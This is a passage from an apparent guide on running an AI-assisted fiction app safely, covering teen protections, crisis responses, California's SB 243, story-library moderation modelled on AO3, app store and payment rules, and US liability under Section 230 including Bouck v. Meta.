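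That saves almost $23,000 but leaves 240 minors in an adult app. The saving may be reasonable if the app offers gentle village mysteries. An app that offers explicit romance should check everyone.

The developer has to arrange its own age checks, because OpenAI runs age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, not on other companies' apps. A provider could build a similar system using safety identifiers, but it would need to know less about writers if the developer checked their ages and sent only their age groups.

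### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of apps for teenagers

OpenAI added Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to its Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations. The model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay and should not help a teenager conceal harm. If there is a credible risk, it should suggest involving a parent or another trusted adult.

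OpenAI extended the principles in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the model should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A dragon in a teenager's story can presumably still love its rider, but a character who tells the reader "I missed you today" is much closer to what OpenAI wants to prevent.

OpenAI wrote these principles for ChatGPT. The Model Spec also covers models that developers reach through the API, but there the model may get no indication that the user is a teenager. So a developer can't assume that teenage users will get the same protection as on ChatGPT.

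The developer's own obligations come from OpenAI's usage policies. These forbid promoting unhealthy dieting to minors and exposing them to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic violence, sex or self-harm. They also forbid "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". "Underaged" could refer to the user or the character, but it probably means the user, because the rule appears under a heading about teenagers' use of OpenAI's services. Read literally, the rule could prevent a fifteen-year-old from fighting a goblin in an adventure game. The Model Spec's word "immersive" suggests that OpenAI is more concerned about first-person play than about a narrated battle. Even so, a developer planning a game for teenagers should ask OpenAI before building it.

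OpenAI also offers developers ready-made rules for its filter model, gpt-oss-safeguard. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six sets, on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, age-restricted goods, and romantic or violent roleplay. None is specifically about suicide or self-harm, so developers have to add their own rules on those. OpenAI calls the rules a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. The maker of an adventure game would need to adapt the rules on violent roleplay.

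Anthropic restricts its own consumer products to adults but lets developers build for minors. Its guidelines for organisations serving minors call for additional safeguards, which may include age verification, content filtering, monitoring and teaching materials on safe use. Organisations must tell users they are dealing with an AI. They must also obey child-safety and privacy laws, such as the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and should say publicly that they do. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, but warns that such measures can fail and do not replace the developer's own.

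Anthropic says it will audit these organisations periodically. If an app has a high violation rate and lacks the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask the developer to add them, and may suspend the account if the developer refuses or the violations continue. This flexibility suits a small team, but the guidelines don't define a high violation rate or specify which technical safeguards are compulsory. A developer should agree on a list of required safeguards with Anthropic before launch.

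### Character.AI's changes for teenagers

In 2024 Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, tried to make open-ended chat safer for teenagers by introducing a separate version for them with a more cautious model. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, including one over the death of Megan Garcia's son, it decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s.

Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took effect on November 25. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) noted that the cautious teenage version would disappear the same day. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company looked for underage users by combining its own age estimates, based partly on users' conversations, with outside tools such as Persona.

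Character.AI offered teenagers a format called Stories instead of chat. The reader picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. The company has much more control over where the plot goes than it does in a chat, and a character has less opportunity to become the reader's confidant.

Stories also gives a teenager less to write, which is a loss in a creative product. A teenager who only chooses between a forest path and a bridge reveals very little, so the app is less likely to notice that something is wrong. An app like this should offer help in a fixed place on the screen instead of relying on detection.

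The announcements give dates and features but no results. A page by Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms the restriction, but that doesn't show the restriction kept teenagers out of adult chats. To judge whether the changes worked, researchers would need to know how many minors passed as adults, how many accepted Stories, and how many moved to a less careful service. If most of them moved, the ban could have made Character.AI safer without making teenagers safer. The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 doesn't show whether the changes worked either.

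Other developers can copy some of this. A company that rents a hosted model usually can't order a special version for teenagers, but without the provider's help it can use a stricter system prompt and filter for them, or offer them a format with fewer open-ended turns.

### When a character's despair may be the user's own

Suppose an adult on the example app has spent three weeks writing about Tomas, a lighthouse keeper whose brother drowned. Late one night, Tomas says that he is tired of tending the lamp and that the ships would manage without him. Grieving characters say such things, so this line alone is no reason to interrupt the story.

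A few turns later, Tomas can't face another Monday at the office, though he is a lighthouse keeper and has no office. Then the user stops using the character's name and types, "I don't think anyone would notice if I was gone." By now the user is probably writing about themselves.

After the first line, the model can let Tomas be sad, but it should not present death as a relief or describe a method. When the office appears, the model should step outside the story and ask a short question, such as "Is this still Tomas, or is some of it about you?" If the user says it is only the story, the model can usually continue it while staying attentive.

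After the last line, the model should stop the story and answer the person directly. It should acknowledge what they said, ask whether they are safe and encourage them to contact a crisis service or someone they trust. It shouldn't give this advice in the voice of Tomas's dead brother.

The system prompt has to make this possible. An instruction never to break character could delay the response or make it strange. The developer should instead tell the model when to leave the story, how to ask the question, and how to mark its reply so that the app can react.

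The app can then show a helpline for the user's country from a list the developer maintains, since a model may get a telephone number wrong. It should save the draft and not punish the user for what they wrote. It should also keep a temporary note that the user may be in distress, because in a very long story the app may stop resending the earliest turns, and the model would then lose the user's disclosure. The note is sensitive, so the developer should delete it once it is no longer useful.

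OpenAI has also trained its models to respond to users in distress. Its October 2025 update to the Model Spec added guidance on responding to delusions and mania as well as self-harm, and a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world. That section has root authority, which means system prompts can't override it, so a prompt that told a companion character to discourage the user from seeing friends would conflict with it.

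Showing a crisis message whenever a story turns sad would spare a developer these judgements, but most of the users who saw it wouldn't need it. Suppose 20,000 of the app's daily turns contain a despairing character, and the user is in real distress in 200 of them. The message would be unnecessary 99% of the time. Users would learn to dismiss it, including some who later needed it. Someone writing about a brother's suicide might conclude that the story wasn't welcome, and either abandon it or take it to an app with no safeguards.

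Now suppose the app uses a check that reads the preceding turns, catches 180 of the 200 real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The app would show 1,170 messages a day, about 15% of them to someone in distress. That is far better, but the check would still miss 20 cases. A permanent link to help would give those users somewhere to turn without interrupting anyone.

Failing to notice a person in danger is much worse than annoying a novelist, so the app should accept many false alarms. It can make them less annoying by asking a question first and saving the full crisis message for stronger signs. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that dark roleplay alone is weak evidence of distress.

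### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, puts duties on the "operator" of a companion chatbot platform. An operator is anyone who makes such a platform available to a user in California. For a fiction app, the operator is normally the developer.

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A character-chat app almost certainly qualifies, while a tool that only edits manuscripts probably doesn't. A text adventure with a loyal companion who remembers the player could qualify even if the developer sells it as a game. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless an exemption applies.

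The law exempts some bots in video games. The bot must be a feature of the game, limit its replies to the game, and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. An app built on a general-purpose model would struggle to meet these conditions, since a player can ask the innkeeper about depression. Blocking those subjects might qualify the app for the exemption, but it would also rule out Tomas's story. A format with fixed choices, like Stories, is more likely to qualify.

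An operator covered by the law has several duties:

- It must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- For users it knows are minors, it must disclose that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break.
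- For the same users, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The rule on suicide content fits fiction badly. It applies to adults too, and it does not distinguish encouraging suicide from depicting it. Read literally, it could require a protocol that keeps suicide out of a serious novel. It also requires a referral when "the user" expresses suicidal thoughts, without specifying whether a character's words count. A court might well read both parts more narrowly, but a cautious developer may still show a crisis message whenever a story turns sad.

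From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The example app would report 7.3 million if it showed a message for every despairing character, or about 427,000 with the more selective check. California's Office of Suicide Prevention could learn very little from the larger figure about how many users were in danger. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thinking with evidence-based methods, and a list of sad words is unlikely to qualify.

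The duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives a careless developer a reason not to ask. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, should reduce this problem. As passed in 2025, it requires operating systems and app stores to send apps the user's age bracket from January 2027, and treats a developer who receives that bracket as knowing the user's age range.

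SB 243 is also narrower than OpenAI's policy. Its rule on sexual content for minors does not clearly cover a written sex scene, while OpenAI forbids exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual content in any form. An app that complies with the law could therefore still breach its contract with OpenAI.

Under the law, the model provider has no duty unless it is also an operator, for instance because it runs its own companion app. The developer has to maintain the protocol even though another company trained the model that writes the replies, so it should ask the provider how the model performs on stories about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

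### Other state laws and the federal proposal

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but its reminders that the companion isn't human apply to adults as well as minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds California's definition slightly broader, because New York's refers to whether a chatbot retains the user's history or asks unprompted questions. A developer serving both states could meet both reminder rules by showing every user a notice at the start and every three hours.

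California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills on children's use of social media and chatbots that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A fiction app that has to end a session should save the story and finish the current scene gently. It should also keep the crisis link available after the session ends, in case a teenager has just disclosed something serious.

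US senators from both parties have proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from AI companion chatbots and require age verification. It would also make it a crime for a company to knowingly give children a chatbot that can produce sexual content. The proposal was still a bill in March 2026. If it became law, a character-chat app that relied on declared birth dates would need a stronger check for every user, including adults who had been writing there for years.

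## Running a library of published stories

When a user publishes a story, people who had no part in writing it can read it, and the developer becomes its host. The model provider usually can no longer see the story, and by the time a reader complains, the provider may have deleted its logs.

The developer therefore has to run the library mostly alone. It can learn from fiction archives, sites where users post their own stories, which have argued about what to remove for more than twenty years.

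### Why fans built their own archive

In 2002, FanFiction.net, a large site for stories that fans write about existing characters, banned its highest adult rating and removed the stories that carried it. In May 2007, the blogging service LiveJournal, which many fans used, suspended about 500 journals after a campaign group complained about sexual content involving children. LiveJournal chose the journals largely by the interests listed in their profiles, which didn't show whether a journal promoted abuse or discussed it. The suspended journals included support groups for survivors, fan fiction communities and a group discussing Nabokov's *Lolita*. LiveJournal apologised and restored many of the journals.

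Fans had proposed an archive of their own earlier that month, partly because a company planned to make money from fan fiction. The LiveJournal suspensions increased support for the idea, and Archive of Our Own (AO3) opened to the public in 2009. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* describes a pattern in which commercial sites welcome fan works to attract users and later prohibit some of those works. FanFiction.net also followed this pattern in 2012, when it removed thousands more stories, many for explicit content.

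The Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit, runs AO3 with volunteers and donations, and the site carries no advertising. By April 2026 it had more than 10 million users and 17 million works, according to AO3 (2026).

### How AO3 labels stories and handles complaints

AO3 accepts any fictional fan work that is legal to post in the United States. Under its *Content Policy*, in force since November 2024, the site does not remove a story for being offensive, but it does act against plagiarism, advertising, harassment, private information about real people, and sexual images of children that are or look like photographs.

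Authors must give each work a rating (General, Teen, Mature, Explicit or Not Rated) and make at least one choice from a list of warnings. Four of the warnings cover graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape, and underage sex. An author can also state that no warnings apply, or choose "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", which means the story might contain any of the four. The last option lets a mystery writer keep a death secret while telling readers they are taking a chance.

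AO3 kept its list of warnings short so that volunteers could enforce it consistently. Authors can also add optional tags, but nobody checks those for accuracy. *An Archive of Their Own* (Fiesler, Morrison and Bruckman, 2016), which draws on interviews with 28 of the site's users and developers, describes the optional warnings as a compromise between readers who wanted to avoid certain content and authors who didn't want to reveal their plots. The interviews are good evidence of what the designers intended, but they can't show how well the labels serve readers who stopped using the site, because they covered only people who use or build it.

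Readers can exclude any rating, warning or tag from their searches. To avoid a subject completely, they also have to exclude stories whose authors opted out of giving warnings, which can hide many stories that don't contain the subject. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stories contain graphic violence. Of those, 50 carry the violence warning and 50 carry the opt-out label. Another 250 stories carry the opt-out label but contain no violence. A reader who excludes only the warning can still run into 50 violent stories. Excluding the opt-out label as well avoids them but also hides the 250 nonviolent stories.

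AO3 does not check stories before they appear, and it reviews only what someone has reported. Volunteers read each complaint, and the number of complaints does not affect the outcome. If the author has broken no rule, the volunteers do not contact them. If a label is misleading, the volunteers normally ask the author to fix it. If the author doesn't, they can apply the opt-out label themselves, and they rarely remove a story for a misleading label alone.

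For more serious violations, AO3 can hide a work while the author edits it, delete it, or suspend the author. If AO3 deletes a work, it emails the author a copy and explains why. Both the author and the person who complained can appeal, and at least one administrator who did not work on the original case reviews the appeal.

AO3 (2026) counted about 47,500 reports to its policy and abuse team in 2025, or roughly 3 for every 1,000 works. About 36% concerned posts that were not fan works and 26% concerned spam comments, so most of the volunteers' work had little to do with shocking fiction. Violations may be more common than the report rate suggests, because nobody reports a story that nobody has read.

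### AI-generated stories on AO3

AO3 allows AI-generated fan works. In a 2023 statement, *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the Organization for Transformative Works said that if fans use AI to make fan works, preserving the results is part of its mission. Posting many in a short time may still break the spam rules. The statement left room for a later change, but the current content policy contains no rule against AI-generated text.

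Some smaller archives disagree. SquidgeWorld bans AI-generated works, and so does the Silmarillion Writers' Guild, an archive for Tolkien fans. Felagund and Grundy explain in *Fandom Draws the Line* that the Guild's moderators objected to companies training models on writers' work without permission or payment, which conflicts with fan fiction's customs of asking permission and not making a profit.

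A ban is hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a story. In June 2026, anonymous fans of the television series *Heated Rivalry* published a list of 38 works containing a fragment of formatting code that Anthropic's Claude leaves behind when someone pastes its text straight into AO3. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic’s AI Reckoning* points out that an author can avoid this test by pasting the text into another document first. The code also doesn't show how much of a story Claude wrote.

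Voluntary labels have not solved this either. About 10,000 works on AO3, fewer than one in 1,000, carry a tag for generative AI, and some of their authors had publicly opposed AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 people by the writing platform Ellipsus, nearly 98% said they avoided writing they suspected was AI-generated. Ellipsus markets itself as an alternative to AI tools, so its respondents were probably more hostile to AI than most readers, but their answers help explain why an author might hide AI use.

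The example app doesn't have this problem inside its own library, because a model helped write every story there. The app can say so once, where readers enter the library, and include a short notice in any copy that a user exports. Before the export, it should warn users that some archives ban AI-assisted work.

### What is different about a story app

An AO3 author has normally written every sentence they post. A user of the example app can produce 8,000 words in an evening of forty turns, and may have skimmed some of the model's paragraphs or forgotten a scene from turn 12. The app can't expect that user to label the story as reliably as someone who spent two months writing it. The app also supplied much of the text, so its developer can't plausibly call itself only a host. This may affect its protection under Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from being treated as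 the publisher of other people's content.

A high volume of new stories also makes complaints a less reliable way to find problems. Suppose one user in 100 publishes a story each day, adding 500 stories to the library. If readers finish 2,000 stories a day and four-fifths of those are old favourites, that leaves 400 readings for the 500 new stories. Many new stories would have no reader to report a problem, so AO3's policy of waiting for complaints would leave them unchecked.

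Reading all 500 stories in full would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts, assuming forty turns per story and half a minute per turn. The developer can instead run a filter over each finished story and have a person check only the flagged passages. The filter from the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of permitted turns, so about a third of forty-turn stories containing only permitted turns would have at least one flag, or about 165 stories a day. At two minutes per story, one person could check the flagged passages in under six hours.

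Reviewing the stories users choose to publish is a much smaller task than reviewing flags from 2 million private turns a day. It also intrudes less on privacy, since the user has already decided to show the story to strangers. The developer should tell users about the review before they publish, because some may prefer to keep the story private.

Scenarios are harder to label than finished stories on AO3 because the label describes only the opening, and the model writes a different continuation for each player. A gentle boarding-school mystery could become very violent in one player's game. To make the label meaningful, the developer has to apply it to the continuation too, for instance by starting a Teen scenario with the stricter filter and a matching system prompt. A player could then loosen these settings within the app's rules.

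Some of AO3's rules don't suit the app. AO3 permits written stories about underage sex if they carry the warning, reasoning that they are generally legal in the United States. It also treats characters of unclear age as adults. The model providers compared earlier forbid sexual content about minors, and some countries criminalise it in writing, so the app has to remove such stories even if the author labels them properly.

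AO3's rule on real people is also too permissive for the app. AO3 allows stories in which a real person is harmed, but may treat one as harassment if the author makes sure that the person sees it, for example by dedicating it to them as a gift. That rule is probably adequate for film stars. But a neighbour whose name, street and limp appear in a story about a murderer could suffer even if the author never sends it to them, because other neighbours might find it.

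### Should a library label or remove disturbing fiction?

Readers disagree about what is disturbing, and a label lets each of them decide whether to read a story, which they can't do if it is removed. A mistaken label also does much less damage than a mistaken removal, because the story is still there and someone can correct the label.

Rules for removal tend to be vague as well. In August 2026 the story site Wattpad banned stories "created primarily for sexual arousal", and some of its writers began moving their work to AO3. Keisha D (2026) argues in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal* that nobody can measure an author's purpose and that writers will cut intimate scenes to be safe. That seems right for a long romance with several explicit chapters, since two careful moderators could easily disagree about its primary purpose.

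Keisha D and AO3 also argue that such rules fall hardest on gay and transgender characters, because some people see a romance between two women as more sexual than the same romance between a man and a woman, but neither gives figures. The LiveJournal suspensions showed that a rule meant to protect children can close the places where survivors of abuse meet. A developer can check whether its moderators and filter treat same-sex romance as more sexual by giving them pairs of stories that differ only in the characters' sex.

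Labels protect only the reader, which is their main weakness. The neighbour is harmed because other people read the story, which Keisha D overlooks in claiming that fiction by definition has no victim. A warning also doesn't make a working poison recipe safer. In May 2023, fans campaigning against racism on AO3 cited a story written to attack fans of colour, which used slurs against Indigenous people. A good label would let readers avoid such a story, but the people it targets would still know that the site hosted it and that others were enjoying it.

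Labels also depend on the author's honesty, and they help people find content as well as avoid it. On AO3, if an author leaves a Mature or Explicit story open to the public, anyone can read it by clicking to accept an adult content warning, which will not stop a curious fourteen-year-old. The example app can do better because it admits only adults, but only if it also keeps adult stories off pages that people can open without an account.

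The developer should label lawful fiction whose only likely harm is to a reader who didn't want it. It should remove stories that break the fixed rules, give usable dangerous instructions or target an identifiable person. Some cases will still be difficult, such as a cruel satire of a mayor, which targets a real person but which a good library should probably keep.

### What app stores and payment companies require

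AO3 sells nothing and has no official app, so app stores and card companies have little influence over what it hosts. The example app sells subscriptions and reaches many of its users through Google's and Apple's app stores.

Google's rules for AI-generated content require the developer to use reports from inside the app to improve its filters. A public library also falls under Google's rules for user-generated content. The developer must moderate posts, let users report and block each other, and have users accept its terms before they post. Sexual material is allowed only if it is incidental to an app that is mainly about something else. The app must hide this material by default, behind filters that take at least two actions to switch off, and use an age screen to keep children out.

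Apple likewise asks for a filter, a reporting tool, timely responses, published contact details and a way to block abusive users. It allows incidental adult material from a web-based service if the app hides that material until the user turns it on through the service's website. The safest arrangement for the example app is to open the library on General and Teen stories and put the switch for adult stories on the website. Even that might not satisfy a store if romance with explicit scenes made up most of the library.

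Payment companies can force much quicker changes. In July 2025, itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, comics and books, hid all its adult works from its search and browsing pages. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had written to payment companies about a game involving sexual violence that itch.io had previously hosted. The site said it had to act urgently to protect its ability to take payments and could not warn creators first. It removed some works altogether. About a week later, it began listing free adult works again while it looked for payment companies that would handle the paid ones.

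Most of the creators affected had nothing to do with the game that started the campaign. Hiding works from search is milder than deleting them, since people with a link may still be able to open them, but the creators lose most new readers.

Accurate labels could make such a response narrower. If a payment company objected to one category, a developer with reliable labels could hide only that category in an hour. Without them, it might have to hide all adult fiction and sort it afterwards. The developer should ask its payment company in advance whether it objects to the stories themselves or only to selling them. If it objects only to sales, free stories may be able to stay. The developer should also keep a way to contact authors in bulk so that, unlike itch.io, it can tell them what is happening as soon as it acts.

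### A procedure for the example app's library

Before publishing a story, the author should read it through. The app should then suggest a rating and warnings based on its filter's scores for the whole text, much as a model rates scenarios in AI Dungeon. Authors could choose a stricter rating immediately, but a human reviewer would have to approve a milder one.

The app can use AO3's warnings for violence, major deaths and rape, and add one for suicide and self-harm. Authors can hide a warning from the story's page to protect a twist, but the app should still use it when readers filter their searches. Readers who exclude major deaths then won't see the story, and the warning won't spoil the twist for others. AO3 can't filter this way when an author has declined to say what the story contains.

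The story stays private until the filter has run and a person has checked any flags, which should take no more than a day. A limit of perhaps three new stories per user per day would keep one user from filling the library. Comments need a limit too. AO3 lowered its comment limit after AI contributed to a rise in spam, according to Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025).

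Anyone should be able to complain, including people without an account. The complaint form should ask for the link, the passage and the reason. The table gives suggested deadlines, which the developer should shorten if the law requires it. Copyright notices should follow a separate legal procedure, as they do at AO3.

| Complaint | During the review | If the complaint is right | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
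| Sexual content about minors | Hide the story and preserve the records | Remove it, review the account and make any report the law requires | 24 hours |
| Usable dangerous instructions | Hide the story | Remove the passage and tell the model provider | 24 hours |
| Harm to an identifiable real person | Hide the story if it gives an address or the person is not a public figure | Ask the author to change the details, or remove the story | 2 days |
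| Wrong rating or missing warning | Leave the story up | Correct the label | 7 days |
| Lawful story that offends the reader | Leave the story up | Keep it and explain how to filter it out | 7 days |

Hiding a story after a single complaint invites abuse, since a rival could report a popular author every week. The short deadlines limit the damage. The developer can also stop automatically hiding stories reported by someone who has made several baseless complaints, unless the new complaint concerns minors. Fifty identical complaints should count as one, as they do at AO3.

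When the developer removes a story, it should tell the author which passage broke which rule and whether the author or the model wrote that passage. If the model wrote it, the developer should not penalize the author for failing to notice it, unless the author had steered the model towards it. The developer should send the provider the passage and the turns before it so that the provider can learn from the fault.

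For most violations, the developer should return the story to its author as a private draft and allow 14 days to edit and resubmit it. Emailing the author a copy, as AO3 does, is good practice, but the developer must not send anyone material that may be illegal.

Removing a scenario takes more work. If 300 players have already started from it, their private stories contain its opening, which the app may send to the model again with every turn. The developer should block new games from the scenario at once. If the opening breaks a fixed rule, the developer also has to delete it from those 300 stories and explain why. If the author only gave the scenario the wrong rating, players can keep their games.

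Authors and complainants should have 30 days to appeal, and someone who did not make the first decision should answer within a week. A developer with only one moderator could exchange appeals with another small app or pay an outside reviewer. The developer should publish how many appeals it received and upheld. If a fifth of the appeals about one rule succeed, the rule is probably unclear or the moderators are misreading it.

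The developer also needs to give notice before changing the rules. In 2024, AO3 published its proposed terms and took public comments before its board voted. The new terms took effect on November 19, one day after the comment period ended, which left little time to consider late objections. The developer should leave at least a few weeks between the end of the comment period and the date new terms take effect, unless a law, an app store or a payment company forces it to act sooner.

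Authors also need to know that removing a published story may not erase it. Minkel (2026) reports in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* that a security incident took AO3 offline for two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Readers shared large collections of downloaded stories and built copies of the archive, which prompted thousands of takedown requests. Some authors said they would delete their work when the site returned, but other people already had copies. The example app should explain this risk next to the publish button, particularly to someone writing about their own life.

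## Working out who is liable in American courts

If the neighbour cast as a murderer finds the published story and sues both the app's developer and the model provider, the court may first have to decide whether federal law bars the claim. If it doesn't, the neighbour still has to prove defamation. A family whose child was harmed after using an app would probably argue instead that the app was a defective product, and the model provider could then be sued for supplying a component.

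### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* gives the usual example of a person defamed on Facebook, who can sue the writer but not Meta. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a single paragraph in a fiction app can have several content providers.

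Section 230 doesn't protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, so a developer couldn't use it to defend against a film studio's copyright suit. Where it does apply, a judge can dismiss the case early, which saves a small company the cost of gathering evidence and going to trial.

Many courts treat a service as a content provider if it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The leading case, from 2008, concerned the roommate-finding site Roommates.com. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the appeals court held that Section 230 protected the open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if they wrote something discriminatory. It did not protect search and email systems that the company had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation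 and the presence of children.

Small edits don't usually count as a material contribution. A man sued Google because its search results made it look as if he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google kept its protection because it had only removed spaces and changed the font of other people's text.

A company that loses this protection can still win the case. In 2012 the same appeals court held that fair housing law did not cover the choice of a roommate, so Roommates.com had broken no law with its search system.

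### Three ways a story could defame the neighbour

In one version of the story, the user names the neighbour and accuses them of stealing from a children's charity. The model adds only rain on the windows and a barking dog. The accusation came entirely from the user, so the developer and the model provider both have a good argument for protection. Their argument would be weaker if the model had invented the sum stolen and two witnesses, because those details can make a false accusation more believable.

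In another version, the user types only that the neighbour waves from across the road, and the model adds that the neighbour once went to prison for arson. The provider has a weak claim to Section 230 protection because it trained the model that invented this. The developer can argue that the sentence came from the model provider, which is another content provider. The neighbour can reply that the developer chose the model, requested the text and presented it as part of its own product. Nover notes in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI* that courts will have to decide whether the law treats a model's maker differently from a company that uses the model. Section 230 also protects users, so the person who published the story might make the same argument as the developer.

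The developer faces the greatest risk of liability if its system prompt tells the model to give every real person in a story a criminal secret. In that case, the developer has designed the app to produce the harmful part, much as Roommates.com designed its search system. The provider could argue that it supplied a neutral tool and the developer misused it, but the provider's model still wrote the accusation.

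These cases also differ while the story is private. Defamation requires someone other than the victim to receive the statement. A user who types an accusation and sees it repeated has learned nothing new, so the neighbour probably has no claim until somebody else reads it. But if the model invents the arson conviction, the user has read something new and false about a real person. That could support a claim if the user could reasonably take it as fact, which is less likely in a story than in an answer to a factual question.

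The developer may therefore need to prove who wrote a particular sentence. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises platforms to label users' text and AI text separately. A fiction app should keep these labels after the user edits the story, since a user can turn the model's harmless sentence into libel by changing a name.

### Bouck v. Meta

The arson example closely resembles *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI to write and illustrate some of the advertisements.

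In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case against Meta under Section 230. Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes an experiment the judge relied on. A Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool repeated the offer and added a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". The judge attributed the added language to Meta, even though a user's request had prompted it.

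The neighbour's argument would be stronger in one respect, because the user in the arson example asked only for a wave, while a scammer asks for a fraudulent advertisement.

On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread similar advertisements. Together, the two rulings protected recommending other people's content but not generating new content. For the example app's library, this suggests that recommending a story the user wrote is safer than having the model write part of it. But another federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a child fell outside Section 230, so a developer can't rely on this distinction everywhere.

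The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway. Law professor Eric Goldman explains in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that the judge dismissed the case in June under a federal statute that bars certain securities claims based on state law. The plaintiffs had brought their case within that statute by arguing that Meta had helped make the false statements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July.

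This ending doesn't undo the reasoning about Section 230, and the securities statute would not stop a neighbour from suing for defamation. But the March ruling came from one trial judge, who had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it.

The judge also made a decision about filters that should worry developers. To show that Meta had knowingly assisted the fraud, the plaintiffs pointed out that the advertisements had passed its review system. Meta replied that software had done the review, so nobody there knew about these particular advertisements. The judge rejected that defence because Meta had chosen to use software and the advertisements were obviously absurd. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for having automated review instead of none.

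A story that defames a private person is less likely to look obviously unlawful. The reasoning would matter more if the developer's filter had scored a passage as almost certainly prohibited and the app had published it anyway.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the judge went further than necessary by treating the new text as Meta's own creation. A company that merely assists someone else's wrong is usually liable only if it knew about the wrong, but for some claims the creator can be liable without knowing.

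### Later cases about chatbots

Two defamation cases about chatbots did not involve Section 230. In one, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely connected a radio host to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

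The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but chose to rely on ordinary defamation law. This avoided the risk of a ruling that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots, so the choice is only weak evidence that OpenAI expected to lose a Section 230 argument.

Google made a similar choice in *Starbuck v. Google*, assuming for the purposes of its motion that an AI tool's output could be defamatory. The activist Robby Starbuck had sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that he had failed to show that he suffered damages, that anyone else received the statements, or that Google acted with "actual malice", meaning it knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. In July, Judge Adams (2026) allowed the case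 to continue.

Delaware sets a low standard at this stage, where Judge Adams had to ask only whether Starbuck might possibly succeed. For the time being, Adams accepted a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people. The ruling doesn't show that the number is right or that Google is liable.

Starbuck's complaints to Google may be more relevant to a fiction app. He wrote to its legal department before the 22 statements appeared, and Adams held that Google's alleged failure to act could support a finding of actual malice. A private person such as the neighbour generally doesn't have to prove actual malice, but an ignored complaint would still help show carelessness.

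A notice that every story is fictional would help the developer, as the warnings helped OpenAI. It would help less if the story included the neighbour's real name, street and limp, and if local readers already suspected the crime. Writers have lost defamation cases over novels whose characters were too recognisable as real people.

### Should a company be immune for what its model writes?

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law would not be a defence for content that ChatGPT creates. His view is good evidence of what he intended, but courts interpret the words that Congress passed long before such models existed.

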